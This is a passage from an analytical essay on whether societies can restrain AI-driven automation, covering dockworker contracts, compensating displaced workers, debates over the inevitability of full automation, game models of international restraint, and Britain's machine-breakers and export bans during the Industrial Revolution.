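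The union had said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, and in December 2024 Donald Trump, then president-elect, backed it with a statement against port automation. The contract gives the union less than it asked for. According to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, it keeps the previous contract's ban on equipment "devoid of human interaction". Employers can introduce partial automation if they guarantee jobs alongside it, and both sides must agree on any new technology. According to a union official quoted by WSWS (2025), a socialist site hostile to the deal, disputes that the technology committee can't settle go to binding arbitration within 30 days.

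Fortune (2025) reports that ports gained more leeway to modernise and that top hourly pay will rise by 62% over six years, from $39 to $63. By the end, someone on the top rate who works 2,000 hours a year will earn an extra $48,000 a year. If all 24,000 workers did so, employers would pay about $1.2 billion a year more. The union would have demanded a raise even without the limits on automation, so this sum shouldn't be counted as the cost of the limits. The limits cost ports the savings they would have made by automating, and port operators complain that they are falling behind Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore.

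West Coast ports have no such ban. The contract there lets employers use labour-saving devices and accepts that robotic terminals will displace dockworkers, according to PMA (2025), the West Coast employers' association. At the Long Beach Container Terminal in California, autonomous trucks and cranes have replaced human operators entirely. A company shipping goods from Asia to Chicago could land them at Long Beach and send them on by rail. A company shipping from Europe to New York has much less choice, because automation in Rotterdam doesn't help unload a ship in New York. Employers covered by the ban can't avoid it at their own terminals either.

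Few workers threatened by AI have this advantage. If a country's translators or accountants went on strike against AI, their clients could buy the service from a computer anywhere in the world. The dockworkers also struck while employers still needed them. A terminal without human operators could keep running during a strike, so the ban on full automation protects the union's power to enforce the rest of the contract. USMX's *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025) runs only until September 30, 2030, so the union will have to bargain for the ban again.

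### Paying the losers

If the gains from a change exceed the losses, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. In Rodrik's example, this would cost each of the 51 winners less than 1 of their 5 zlotys. But after the reform passes, the winners are a majority and can keep it without paying. The 51 uncertain voters can foresee this, so a promise of compensation doesn't change their votes.

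A change with fewer winners may be easier to pass. Econoclasm's blog post *Political Economy of Reform* (2008) summarises a result by Jain and Mukand. If voters can decide on compensation after a reform, they may accept a reform that raises total income but still reject one that benefits a majority. Suppose automation gives ten owners 100 each and costs the other 90 people 5 each. The 90 can then vote to tax the owners 600 in total and share the money among themselves. Each of the 90 ends up about 1.7 ahead, and each owner still keeps 40. If everyone expects this, they could all vote for automation.

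This is close to Shulman's picture of voters sharing out the income from land and natural resources, and it is the best argument that compensation could work. But the majority must still be able to tax the owners afterwards. With full automation, a strike would cost the owners nothing. Elections might continue, but they would protect people only as long as those who controlled the machines obeyed the results. Owners might also move their machines or profits to countries with lower taxes.

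People who lose from economic change have sometimes received a lot of help, but they still had power at the time. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how German landowners won protection for their crops after the 1870s by allying with industrialists. In Poland, social spending rose from 10% of national income in 1990 to 21% in 1993, according to figures Rodrik quotes from Jeffrey Sachs, an economist who advised the government. Polish workers could and did vote governments out.

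The more risk-averse voters are, the more confident they must be that a promise to protect their incomes will be kept. Suppose a wage earner has a 40% chance of a tenfold rise in income and a 60% chance of it falling to a tenth of its present level. She would vote no with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of either 1 or 2. If the government promises that nobody's income will fall below its present level, she votes yes with a coefficient of 1 as long as she thinks the promise has at least a one-in-three chance of being kept, but with a coefficient of 2 she needs to be about 93% sure.

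Some ways of paying citizens are harder to reverse than others. The government could give every citizen shares in AI companies before the vote, and a later government would have to tax or seize those shares to take them back. However, other companies might end up earning the profits, and people short of money might sell their shares early. If the state owned the companies and paid everyone a dividend, it could spread the risk over many firms, but whoever controlled the state could redirect the money. A basic income, a regular payment to everyone, is even easier to reverse because a legislature can cut it in any budget.

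Growth would make a fixed payment cheaper to keep up. Suppose a basic income starts at a quarter of national output and keeps the same purchasing power. After ten years of 30% annual growth, it would take less than 2% of output. Owners would save little by abolishing it, which makes a promise to keep paying it more believable. But people who accepted automation in return for a quarter of output would by then receive a tiny share, and they might have no way to demand more.

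Making the change in stages, and paying workers at each stage, could help. Rodrik describes a model by Dewatripont and Roland in which a government needs every worker's consent to shrink state industry but can't tell how much each would lose. To move everyone at once, it has to pay each of them enough to satisfy the worker with the worst prospects. If it goes gradually, workers with better prospects leave first for a smaller payment. With AI, going gradually would also let people who still had jobs stop the process if the government failed to pay those who had already lost theirs. This threat would weaken as fewer jobs remained. The last workers would have nothing left to withhold once they were replaced, so they would have good reason to insist on payment beforehand.

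## The argument that competition leaves no choice

Voters who blocked automation at home would still have no say over what other countries did. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that competition between countries makes full automation inevitable. It compares humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way. On this view, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, and people who dislike full automation can only leave it to others to build.

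The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Recruiting is easier if engineers believe that refusing would change nothing. Erdil and Besiroglu thanked Barnett and Shulman for feedback on their 2023 review of explosive growth, so agreement among these four is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

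### Inventions that several people make at once

Barnett and colleagues infer that inventions come soon after they become possible, because separate inventors have arrived at the same invention at nearly the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues think AI fits the pattern, because they estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

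These cases show that it rarely matters whether one inventor gives up. They don't show what happens when a society tries to stop all its inventors, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Bell. One inventor's refusal can also change the date. Suppose five teams are working on full automation, each has the same chance of success every year, and each would need ten years on average alone. The first success then comes after two years on average. If one team quits, it comes after two and a half. If there were only two teams and one quit, the first success would come five years later on average.

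The second piece of evidence comes from isolated societies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet they too had irrigation, street grids, a concept of zero, currency, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues conclude that the problems societies face often have only one efficient solution.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies that societies have often left useful inventions unused. For example, the Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them to move goods. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals, but Drago points out that people could have pushed handcarts. (His title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to work for individual people, so he has a commercial interest too.)

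The history of the wheel supports Barnett and colleagues on invention but Drago on adoption, and explosive growth depends on adoption. Societies that converge over 10,000 years can also get the same technology many centuries apart, while people deciding about AI care about decades.

To explain why societies have restrained some technologies, Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power had substitutes, unlike nuclear weapons, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They argue that restraint failed when a technology had no substitute. Catholic monarchies censored printers in the 15th and 16th centuries but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism, and smugglers took British machine designs abroad despite an export ban. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption but failed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

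They draw a much narrower conclusion from these cases than the picture of the stream suggests. They say efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" to whoever adopts it. In their view, societies may be able to delay such a technology or regulate its use, but not forgo it.

Encryption is a poor guide even to the narrower claim. Anyone can copy a program or a trained AI model at almost no cost, but an economy that grows by 30% a year also needs chip factories, power stations and robots, which are much harder to smuggle.

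### How competition can override what people want

Allan Dafoe, who studied technological determinism as an academic before he joined Google DeepMind, offers an explanation for why restraint would fail in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He cites an old saying that technology doesn't force anyone to do anything but only opens a door, and adds that "it's military economic competition that forces us through."

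Most groups can ignore a new technology at first, but if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group. Either way, the technology spreads, even if every group would have preferred a world without it.

Farming may have spread like this. Dafoe writes that the median person's health and welfare probably fell after the agricultural revolution, which also gave rise to inequality and warfare. If he is right, the spread of a technology is not evidence that people are better off with it or would have voted for it.

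Historians who study inventions in detail find people with competing ideas making real choices. Early on, nobody could have known what form the bicycle would take. Dafoe accepts this, but thinks such studies can't explain patterns that last for centuries. He wants people who hope to shape history to put their effort where it will have lasting effects, not where competitors will cancel it out.

On his theory, people have more freedom where competition is weak. One of Drago's examples fits this well. He says that many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states because they lacked the kind of competition that produces them, and so organised themselves in other ways.

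The strength of competition also varies over time. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders are more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology when states compete harder, because they fear becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion. If competition between states eased, they might therefore adopt AI more slowly even without an AI treaty.

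Treaties may have trouble separating military AI from other AI. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) puts AI in the same class as electricity, which is used throughout the economy as well as by armies. If this is right, a treaty that covered only weapons would leave much of AI's military advantage in place.

### A tenfold gap in ten years

An economy growing 30% a year becomes 13.8 times as large in ten years, while one growing 3% a year becomes 1.34 times as large. If two countries started with equal economies and grew at these rates, the faster-growing economy would then be about ten times the size of the other. The table shows how the gap widens, and what share of its output the slower-growing country would have to spend on its armed forces to match a rival that spends 3% of its own.

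| Years | Output at 30% growth | Output at 3% growth | Ratio | Military spending needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.03 | 1.3 | 4% of output |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.09 | 2.0 | 6% |
| 5 | 3.71 | 1.16 | 3.2 | 10% |
| 10 | 13.8 | 1.34 | 10.3 | 31% |
| 15 | 51.2 | 1.56 | 32.9 | 99% |

For about five years, the slower country could keep up by spending a share of its output that states have spent before. After fifteen years, it would have to spend almost everything it produced. A country that waited three years and then also grew at 30% a year would stay at about half its rival's size, unless it could catch up by copying the rival's technology. So a country would fall much further behind by forgoing AI than by briefly delaying it.

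A larger economy doesn't automatically bring military dominance. North Korea is very poor, yet its nuclear weapons deter far richer enemies. A tenfold economic lead would be decisive only if it produced weapons or defences that made existing nuclear deterrents useless. Shulman worries that advanced AI could radically change deterrence between states. Leaders might race merely because they feared this.

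### Countries that would break ranks

Shulman's other mechanism is the regulatory haven, a place that attracts an activity by permitting what others forbid. In his example, the United States blocks construction that would give its people incomes of a million dollars or more. He thinks the United Arab Emirates would then allow it, and could multiply its own income a hundredfold. The country has already built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi by offering businesses a favourable environment. He also expects a haven's success to encourage stricter countries to change their rules.

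Shulman thinks a few countries that welcomed AI could eventually realise its full effect, whereas a few that welcome nuclear power can't supply the whole world with electricity. The automated economies could expand at home, then among their trading partners, and later over the oceans and into space.

If a haven growing at 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, starts at one-fiftieth the size of a country growing at 3%, it would need almost 17 years to overtake it. Shulman has faster rates in mind, and a haven that doubled its output every year would catch up in about six years.

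Until then, the haven would depend on other countries, above all for chips. Shulman notes that Dutch participation is very important to American export controls because the Netherlands leads in making the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. A coalition of chip-making countries could keep a small haven short of hardware for years. But the coalition would break up if one great power began supplying the haven to gain an advantage over another. Havens are therefore a serious threat to restraint mainly while the great powers are rivals.

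### Restraint as a game between two states

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to hold back AI-driven growth or race ahead. The payoffs below are invented. Each cell lists state A's payoff first and state B's second.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by racing and only 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 2, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each state does better by breaking it.

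Monitoring can change the result. Suppose that a state which discovers cheating in time starts racing too, and that the chance of discovering it in time is *p*. A state that cheats can then expect

*p* × 2 + (1 − *p*) × 10,

compared with 6 if it keeps the agreement. Cheating doesn't pay if *p* is at least one-half. Restraint can then hold without a world government, as long as each state believes that the other would respond.

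The more a state could gain by racing alone, the more likely monitoring must be to catch it. If racing alone were worth 20 instead of 10, the chance of discovery would have to be at least 78%, whereas 20% would be enough if it were worth 7. Inspections that worked for earlier arms agreements might therefore fail for AI because states would have more to gain by cheating. Inspections also have to work quickly. In the compounding example, a state that discovers cheating after one year faces a rival about a quarter larger than itself, but after five years the rival is more than three times as large.

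States can also make restraint more attractive by sharing the benefits. If mutual restraint were worth 8 to each, a 25% chance of discovery would be enough. Shulman recommends deals of this kind. He thinks countries that contribute to AI, such as the Netherlands, should ask for assurances now, perhaps by treaty, that a leading power won't claim the resources of the oceans and space for itself. He thinks they should also build enough expertise to check how the leader's AI systems behave, and could station their own staff where companies train those systems. Governments would need to track where the most important chips are, and he warns that this takes years to set up.

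The game changes completely if racing is dangerous for the winner too. Suppose the risk of losing control of AI reduces the value of racing alone from 10 to 5, and the other payoffs stay the same. Each state now wants to hold back if the other does, and to race only if the other races. If *q* is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is the better choice when

6*q* ≥ 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*),

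which means when *q* is at least two-thirds. Neither state has to threaten the other. Inspections only have to make each of them sufficiently confident that the other is holding back.

Leaders who disagree about the dangers of AI may therefore misjudge one another. One who thinks a race would be disastrous may see no reason for anyone to cheat, while a rival who thinks it would be safe is tempted to. A state that discovers cheating may also sabotage or attack its rival instead of just joining the race. Wiblin suggested to Shulman that one bloc might regard another's sudden lead as almost a hostile act. Fear of such a response could discourage cheating, but it would also make war more likely when cheating occurred.

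### How long limits could last

In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu thought regulation was unlikely to block explosive growth, partly because it would need international coordination. They accepted that governments could limit the largest training runs for some time, because these runs need so much hardware, and that visible failures of AI systems might scare people into acting. But they thought limits would be hard to maintain for decades, because so much output and military power would be at stake.

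Training an AI system to a given standard also gets cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that better software halves the computing needed every 9 to 16 months. If hardware costs also halve every two and a half years, a $1 billion training run would cost about $345,000 after ten years at the slower pace of software progress and about $6,000 at the faster one. The estimates come from computer vision and are very uncertain, but at either price a regulator would have far more people to watch. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the computing needed could in principle fall to what a human brain uses to learn, and that policing training runs that small would take more surveillance than any state has attempted.

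However, building a large automated economy would take more than a cheap training run. Their growth model assumes $15,000 of hardware per AI worker, so 100 million workers would need $1.5 trillion of it. If hardware prices kept falling at the same pace, this workforce would still cost about $94 billion after a decade, not counting robots, factories or power stations. Better software could reduce the cost further. A small group might hide a training run from inspectors, but it could hardly hide a large automated economy. A treaty that limited chip production and large data centres could therefore slow growth long after governments had lost control of who could train a capable system.

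The two economists start their discussion of AI regulation with nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect and hasn't stopped weapons from spreading. They also admit that history offers little guidance, since few earlier technologies, if any, could have raised output tenfold. They conclude that regulation might delay AI's economic effects, but see no compelling reason to expect it to keep growth at historical rates for several decades.

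Two years later, they and Barnett called full automation inevitable. Their new essay adds examples of simultaneous invention and isolated societies but doesn't analyze how a treaty might work or fail, so their greater confidence is hard to justify.

### What investors have to believe

Companies are already competing hard for the people who can build advanced AI. Drago reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and reportedly added another $500 million after he refused. Offers like that make sense only if a company hopes for very large returns.

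Investors can have such hopes even if they expect governments to restrict AI. Suppose a $1 billion data centre would bring in $5 billion if governments allowed full automation, but only $400 million if they didn't. The investment breaks even if there is a 13% chance that governments will allow it. An investor who thinks restrictions are 80% likely still expects $1.32 billion, so she builds. Governments that want to discourage her have to convince her that their restrictions are nearly certain and will last.

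Suppliers can be more cautious. According to Shulman, the chipmaker TSMC and the chip-equipment maker ASML could expand faster if they were confident of demand, but chip companies that build too much before a slump can go bankrupt. Credible limits on AI could slow growth years before they took effect, because fewer companies would risk building factories. A widespread belief that automation is inevitable encourages companies to build, which makes automation more likely.

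Once the data centres exist, their owners have a strong reason to fight any limits. Dafoe calls the inertia that sunk costs give to a system "technological momentum". For example, it is hard to create a dense centre for pedestrians in a city built around cars. Limits would meet less resistance if governments introduced them before most of the money was spent.

### Choosing what to build first

Drago agrees that incentives are powerful, but thinks people can choose which technologies to develop first. Governments subsidised renewable energy before it could compete, and it became cheap enough to rival fossil fuels. The United States reached the Moon by spending far more than any market would have paid. Today's AI industry also owes a lot to decisions that didn't look profitable, such as Google's publication of the design behind modern language models and the donations that started OpenAI.

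In each of these cases, people sped something up, which is much easier than holding something back because one determined country or company can do it alone. But a new technology can also reduce demand for an older one, as renewable energy has done with coal. Drago hopes to prevent full automation in this way.

His alternative is AI that helps people do their work instead of replacing them. He expects a huge market for it, since people will pay for tools that keep them employed, and he thinks large sales would make the tools better and cheaper. But this opportunity may not last, because people who have already lost their jobs can't buy much.

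Barnett and colleagues think such tools will lose in the end, and give cleaning as an example. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

Drago thinks his kind of AI could bring explosive growth "and all the while keep the future human." With a fixed number of workers, ten years of growth at 30% would leave each worker directing almost 14 times as much production as at the start. Workers may be able to do that for a while, but as each person had more machines to direct, a country would gain more and more by letting the machines run on their own. Countries that insisted on human direction would then face the pressure that Dafoe describes.

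Drago mainly objects to making people economically unnecessary. He quotes an estimate Barnett made earlier in 2025, of a one-in-three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years. Mechanize expects people to live on government support, investments and charity instead. Drago shares the fear that those in power would stop paying people they no longer needed. He points to the many oil states whose rulers have profited while most of their citizens suffered.

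He also calls the inevitability thesis unfalsifiable. If a society adopts a technology, supporters of the thesis can say that the advantage was decisive, and if it doesn't, they can say that the advantage was too small or that adoption will come later. This is a fair criticism of the broad claim that humanity will develop the same technologies whatever it chooses. It applies less to the narrow claim, because researchers can estimate how large and quick an advantage is, and whether substitutes exist, without knowing who adopted the technology. Barnett and colleagues could make a testable prediction by giving numbers in advance. They might say, for example, that no technology able to double a country's output within ten years will go unused for more than twenty years once several rival countries can build it. A single clear exception would then be evidence against the prediction.

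People may also get better at coordinating. The states that failed to control printing or encryption could not count every press or every copy of a program, but future inspectors might be able to locate nearly every advanced chip, perhaps with the help of AI. Cheating would then be easier to detect, and agreements that fail today might hold. But this improvement would have to come soon. Shulman warns that if AI takes over AI research, the capability of AI software might double in a month rather than in about a year, as it does now, leaving regulators very little time to react.

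### The part of the thesis that survives

A country would find it very hard to forgo full automation for decades if its rivals were automating and it couldn't restrain them. It would probably have to automate too, or accept that others could dictate to it. This part of the argument is persuasive if automation brings the growth and military power its supporters expect. But rivals might still agree to hold back together, depending on how much the winner would gain, how dangerous the race is and how well compliance can be monitored.

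The thesis doesn't settle the timing either. Barnett and colleagues say that people can hasten full automation, and concede that delay may be possible. They therefore argue against delay on the separate ground that full automation is desirable, because it would bring great wealth and cures that could extend billions of lives. People who agree that automation will come eventually can still disagree about whether they want it in ten years or forty.

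Competition also doesn't require growth of 30%, because a country only has to avoid falling too far behind its fastest rival. If two countries started at the same size and one grew at 3% a year, after ten years it would be about a tenth of its rival's size if the rival grew at 30%, but about half if the rival grew at 10%. An agreement among a few leading powers to grow more slowly would therefore ease the pressure on every country that hadn't signed it too.

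## Britain's machines, 1770s to 1840s

Britain during the Industrial Revolution is the closest precedent for a society facing a jump in growth. From the 1770s to the 1840s, machines took over work that had supported whole districts, and many people who lost that work tried to stop the machines. Few of these workers could vote. Parliament sent soldiers to protect the machines, and growth continued.

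### The machine-breakers

James Hargreaves's spinning jenny let one person drive many spindles from a single wheel, eventually up to a hundred according to the encyclopedia article *Machine Breaking*. Crowds in Lancashire destroyed his machines in the late 1760s, and he moved to Nottinghamshire. *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005) describes a crowd around Blackburn in 1779 that demolished every jenny with more than 24 spindles and every carding engine, a machine that prepares fibres for spinning. The crowd spared the smaller jennies, so it did not oppose all machines.

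The Luddite movement, named after the legendary apprentice Ned Ludd, began in 1811 among East Midlands workers who knitted stockings and lace on frames. Within a year they had destroyed about 1,000 of some 25,000 frames. Woollen workers in Yorkshire and cotton weavers in Lancashire followed in 1812, and smaller waves of attacks continued until early 1817. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, finds that the Midlands workers at first broke frames mostly to force employers to raise wages or make other concessions. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot". Yorkshire workers objected to the machines themselves, because shearing frames did the skilled work of finishing cloth.

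The largest wave began in Kent in August 1830, when farm labourers and village craftsmen attacked threshing machines. They also burned farmhouses, drove out the officials who ran poor relief, and sent threatening letters signed by a mythical "Captain Swing", according to Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019). They asked for higher wages, lower tithes (the church's charge on farm produce) and reform of Parliament.

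The state answered the Luddites and the Swing rioters with force, though by Horn's count the two movements together had killed two people. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in early 1812, and the government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had at the start of his campaign in Portugal and Spain in 1808. Courts hanged more than thirty Luddites. After the Swing riots, a special commission passed 252 death sentences, of which 19 ended in execution, and courts sent hundreds of others to prison or to Australia.

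### Did the machines cause the riots?

England had other troubles in 1830, including a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) try to separate the effect of threshing machines from the effects of these other troubles. Threshing loosens grain from its husks, and labourers did it by hand in winter, when it supplied up to half their income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive.

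The two economists searched nearly 119,000 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines. They added machines listed in farm surveys and matched them all to 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

That comparison could mislead. Farmers may have avoided machines where they feared trouble, which would hide part of the effect, and parishes with machines may have been restless for other reasons. Caprettini and Voth therefore use differences in soil to isolate the effect of the machines. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, for reasons unrelated to how restless their labourers were, and clearly fewer riots. Using only the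 differences in machine numbers that come from soil, they estimate that each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots between 1830 and 1832.

The direction of this result is convincing, partly because soil made no difference to unrest before 1830. The size is harder to believe. The sources record about 600 machines, which at 6.4 riots each would have caused more than 3,800 riots, but there were only about 3,000. At the low end of the statistical margin, about 3.2 riots per machine, they would account for roughly 1,900. The newspapers also missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but machines had been advertised in only 36 of them, so each recorded machine probably represents several real ones. Wheat farming may also have caused discontent for reasons unrelated to machines.

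Labourers who could find work elsewhere rioted less. In the half of parishes closer to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers kept animals. These comparisons don't use the soil method, so they are only suggestive. If they are right, full automation could provoke more resistance than threshing machines did, since no growing industry would hire the people it displaced. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs.

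The riots also delayed the adoption of machines. Horn reports that threshing machines did not return in similar numbers to most of southern England for at least a generation. An earlier version of the economists' study, *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in riot areas, though the published article doesn't repeat this finding.

### Why the state took the machines' side

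For much of the eighteenth century, officials often sided with the workers. Local magistrates could set wages, and Horn thinks that protests led to concessions in many and perhaps most disputes. Custom and some old laws restricted new machines. But Parliament repealed the remaining protective laws for the woollen trade in 1809 and the apprenticeship laws in 1814. Workers who had once been able to ask the authorities to enforce existing rules now needed a new law from a Parliament that most of them had no part in electing.

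Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the landowners who dominated Parliament were willing to allow this because they expected to keep their power as industry grew. The machine-breakers didn't frighten them enough to change their minds. Horn argues that without a serious threat of revolution, the government could repress protest freely, and manufacturers learned to rely on that repression.

Fear that production would move abroad may have mattered too. The clearest evidence is a resolution that Lancashire's magistrates passed after the attacks of 1779. They said that destroying machines in Lancashire would only move them to another county, and that if Parliament banned them throughout Britain, foreigners would set them up instead, to the loss of British trade. *Artisans Abroad* (Bensimon, 2023) quotes a judge who warned in 1799 that if others took Britain's manufactures, "Alas, all is over". When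 parliamentary committees discussed child labour in 1833 and 1841, opponents of shorter hours in the lace industry pointed to foreign competition.

This evidence shows that people held the fear and used it in argument, but not that it decided policy. The judge was trying men accused of luring workers to France in wartime, so he was worried about losing technology, not about what would happen if Britain banned it. Lace manufacturers had an interest in resisting shorter hours. And a government of property owners had reason enough to send troops against people destroying property, whatever it believed about foreign trade.

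The magistrates' prediction was reasonable within Britain. An attack on machinery in Leicester in 1787 seems to have kept mechanised spinning out of the town for a generation, but other towns kept spinning by machine. Woollen workers in the West Country resisted longest and most successfully, but this didn't save their trade. The region lost ground to Yorkshire, although the resistance may not have been the cause.

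### Places that held machines back

In France, crowds broke machines during the Revolution of 1789, and the memory discouraged French manufacturers from installing new ones. A review of Horn's book, *The Path Not Taken* (2012), describes his argument that machine-breaking led the French state to intervene and set France on a different path to industrialisation from England's. Around 1817, British ironmaking was probably about 35 years ahead of French ironmaking, according to Bensimon, though war and blockade must explain part of the gap. The French ironmaster Georges Dufaud then visited Wales, hired British ironworkers and copied their methods. By the mid-1840s he managed the fifth-largest iron producer in France. Resistance helped to delay the technology in France, but the country still adopted it.

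Elsewhere on the Continent, craft guilds, which controlled entry to skilled trades, kept some machines out. The economic historian Joel Mokyr counts the weakness of British guilds among Britain's advantages. Klaus Desmet and Stephen Parente, economists who have studied Italian guilds, attribute the strength of guilds to the size of the market. In a small market, a new machine can't earn back its cost, so workers have no reason to organise against it. In a larger market, the machine is profitable, but not enough to overcome a guild's resistance. In a very large market, the profits are enough, and the guild dissolves.

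If this is right, a single occupation would find it very hard to hold back AI that made explosive growth possible, because the profits from replacing its members would be so large. A guild's power also depended on its geographic reach, since merchants could get around a guild that policed only one town by buying cloth from the next.

### Keeping the machines at home

Britain wanted the growth its machines brought, but didn't want to share the machines with other countries. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. A notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, gives the penalty for luring a skilled worker abroad as £500 and a year in prison, rising to £1,000 and two years for a second offence. Another notice extends the export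 ban to machine parts, models and plans. Workers who emigrated could lose their nationality and property.

Artisans emigrated despite the ban. About 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers moved to France between 1710 and 1800, by an estimate that Bensimon cites. Customs officers couldn't easily tell skilled emigrants from unskilled ones, and the threat of prosecution at home gave artisans who had left less reason to return. In 1822, an informer told the government that smugglers packed machinery in separate parcels and sent it to Rye, on the south coast, from where fishermen took it across the Channel. In 1816, three Nottingham lacemakers reportedly smuggled a lace machine to Calais. By the 1830s, the French lace industry centred there was competing with Nottingham.

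A lack of skill sometimes held foreigners back more than the law did. A mechanic built a jenny in Philadelphia within about five years of Hargreaves's 1770 patent. But the spinning mule was more complicated, and when somebody shipped one there in 1783, the man who tried to assemble it failed. Foreign employers therefore wanted British workers as much as British machines. Samuel Slater left Derbyshire for America after he read that Pennsylvania had rewarded a builder of textile machinery.

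Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, follows the policy through the records of the Board of Trade, which ran it. He finds that it became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite officials' great ingenuity. Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting many machines, so people who could build the banned machines were free to leave. The Board could license exceptions, and between 1825 and 1843 it refused only about 10% of 2,098 applications.

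William Gladstone, then president of the Board of Trade, proposed repeal in 1843. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, has him calling the ban "nugatory", meaning without effect. Belgian manufacturers now made good machines at prices 20% to 30% above the British. If they could import British machines legally, Gladstone reckoned that transport and import duties would leave them a saving of only 5% to 10%. Since machinery made up about 5% of the value of finished goods, repeal would make foreign goods cheaper by

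5% × 5% = 0.25% at the least and 5% × 10% = 0.5% at the most.

British machine-makers also lost orders because of the ban. Belgian exports of machinery rose from £69,000 in 1834 to an average of £146,000 over the five years before Gladstone spoke. Parliament repealed the ban that August.

By the time Gladstone argued for repeal, rivals could already build their own machines, so his figures don't show that the ban had never worked. He said that when foreigners depended on smuggled machines, they had paid 50% more than British manufacturers. That handicap may have prolonged Britain's lead by some years. But Britain was trying to stay ahead of other countries, and no group of countries had agreed to slow down together. The ban's failure is therefore weak evidence that competition would defeat every attempt at joint restraint.

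### What workers received

Output per worker rose long before most workers felt much benefit. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that it grew by 37% between 1800 and 1840 while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) stagnated. Charles Feinstein found that the living standard of the average working-class family improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s, or at most 0.2% a year. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson were more optimistic in 1983. They thought real wages had changed little before about 1820 but rose quickly afterwards.

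The disagreement is largely about prices, unemployment and how to count the harms of living in crowded towns. It matters for judging the bargain because a labourer who started work in 1790 could have enjoyed the gains in middle age if Lindert and Williamson are right, but probably died before they arrived if Feinstein is right.

Averages also hide what happened to particular trades. Men who operated Nottingham's lace machines earned 30 to 40 shillings a week in 1824, according to Bensimon, but 24 in 1828, 18 in 1833 and 15 in 1857. Their pay fell by at least half even though their skills suited the new machines, but 1824 was a boom year just after an important patent expired. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* describes E. P. Thompson's claim that Britain's handloom weavers virtually disappeared because nobody replaced those who died, and because poverty killed others early. Other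 historians have disputed this.

Someone who knew all this in 1790 might reasonably have voted against the machines to protect herself, or for them to benefit her great-grandchildren. Michael Strain is right that later generations are glad nobody stopped industrialisation, but part of their gain came at the expense of people who lost their livelihoods and received little in return.

### Would a wider vote have changed the outcome?

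Before 1832, only a small minority of men could vote. Giving labourers the vote might not have produced a ban on machines, because the protesters seldom asked for one. Griffin concludes that they generally objected to what machines did to work and social relations, not to new technology as such. Their political allies disagreed about machines. William Cobbett, the best-known radical journalist of the time, told the Luddites in 1816 that there could be no solid objection to machinery, since employers would use the wages they saved to pay for other work. By 1831, after the Swing riots, he thought farm labourers should do the threshing instead of machines.

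The losses were also concentrated. About 86% of parishes had no Swing riot, and many voters would have bought cheaper cloth without competing with a power loom. A national majority might have accepted the machines and also voted for minimum wages, limits on hours or better poor relief. Local votes could have gone differently, since a town of hand-spinners had strong reasons to refuse a spinning mill. But production could then have moved to a town that accepted one.

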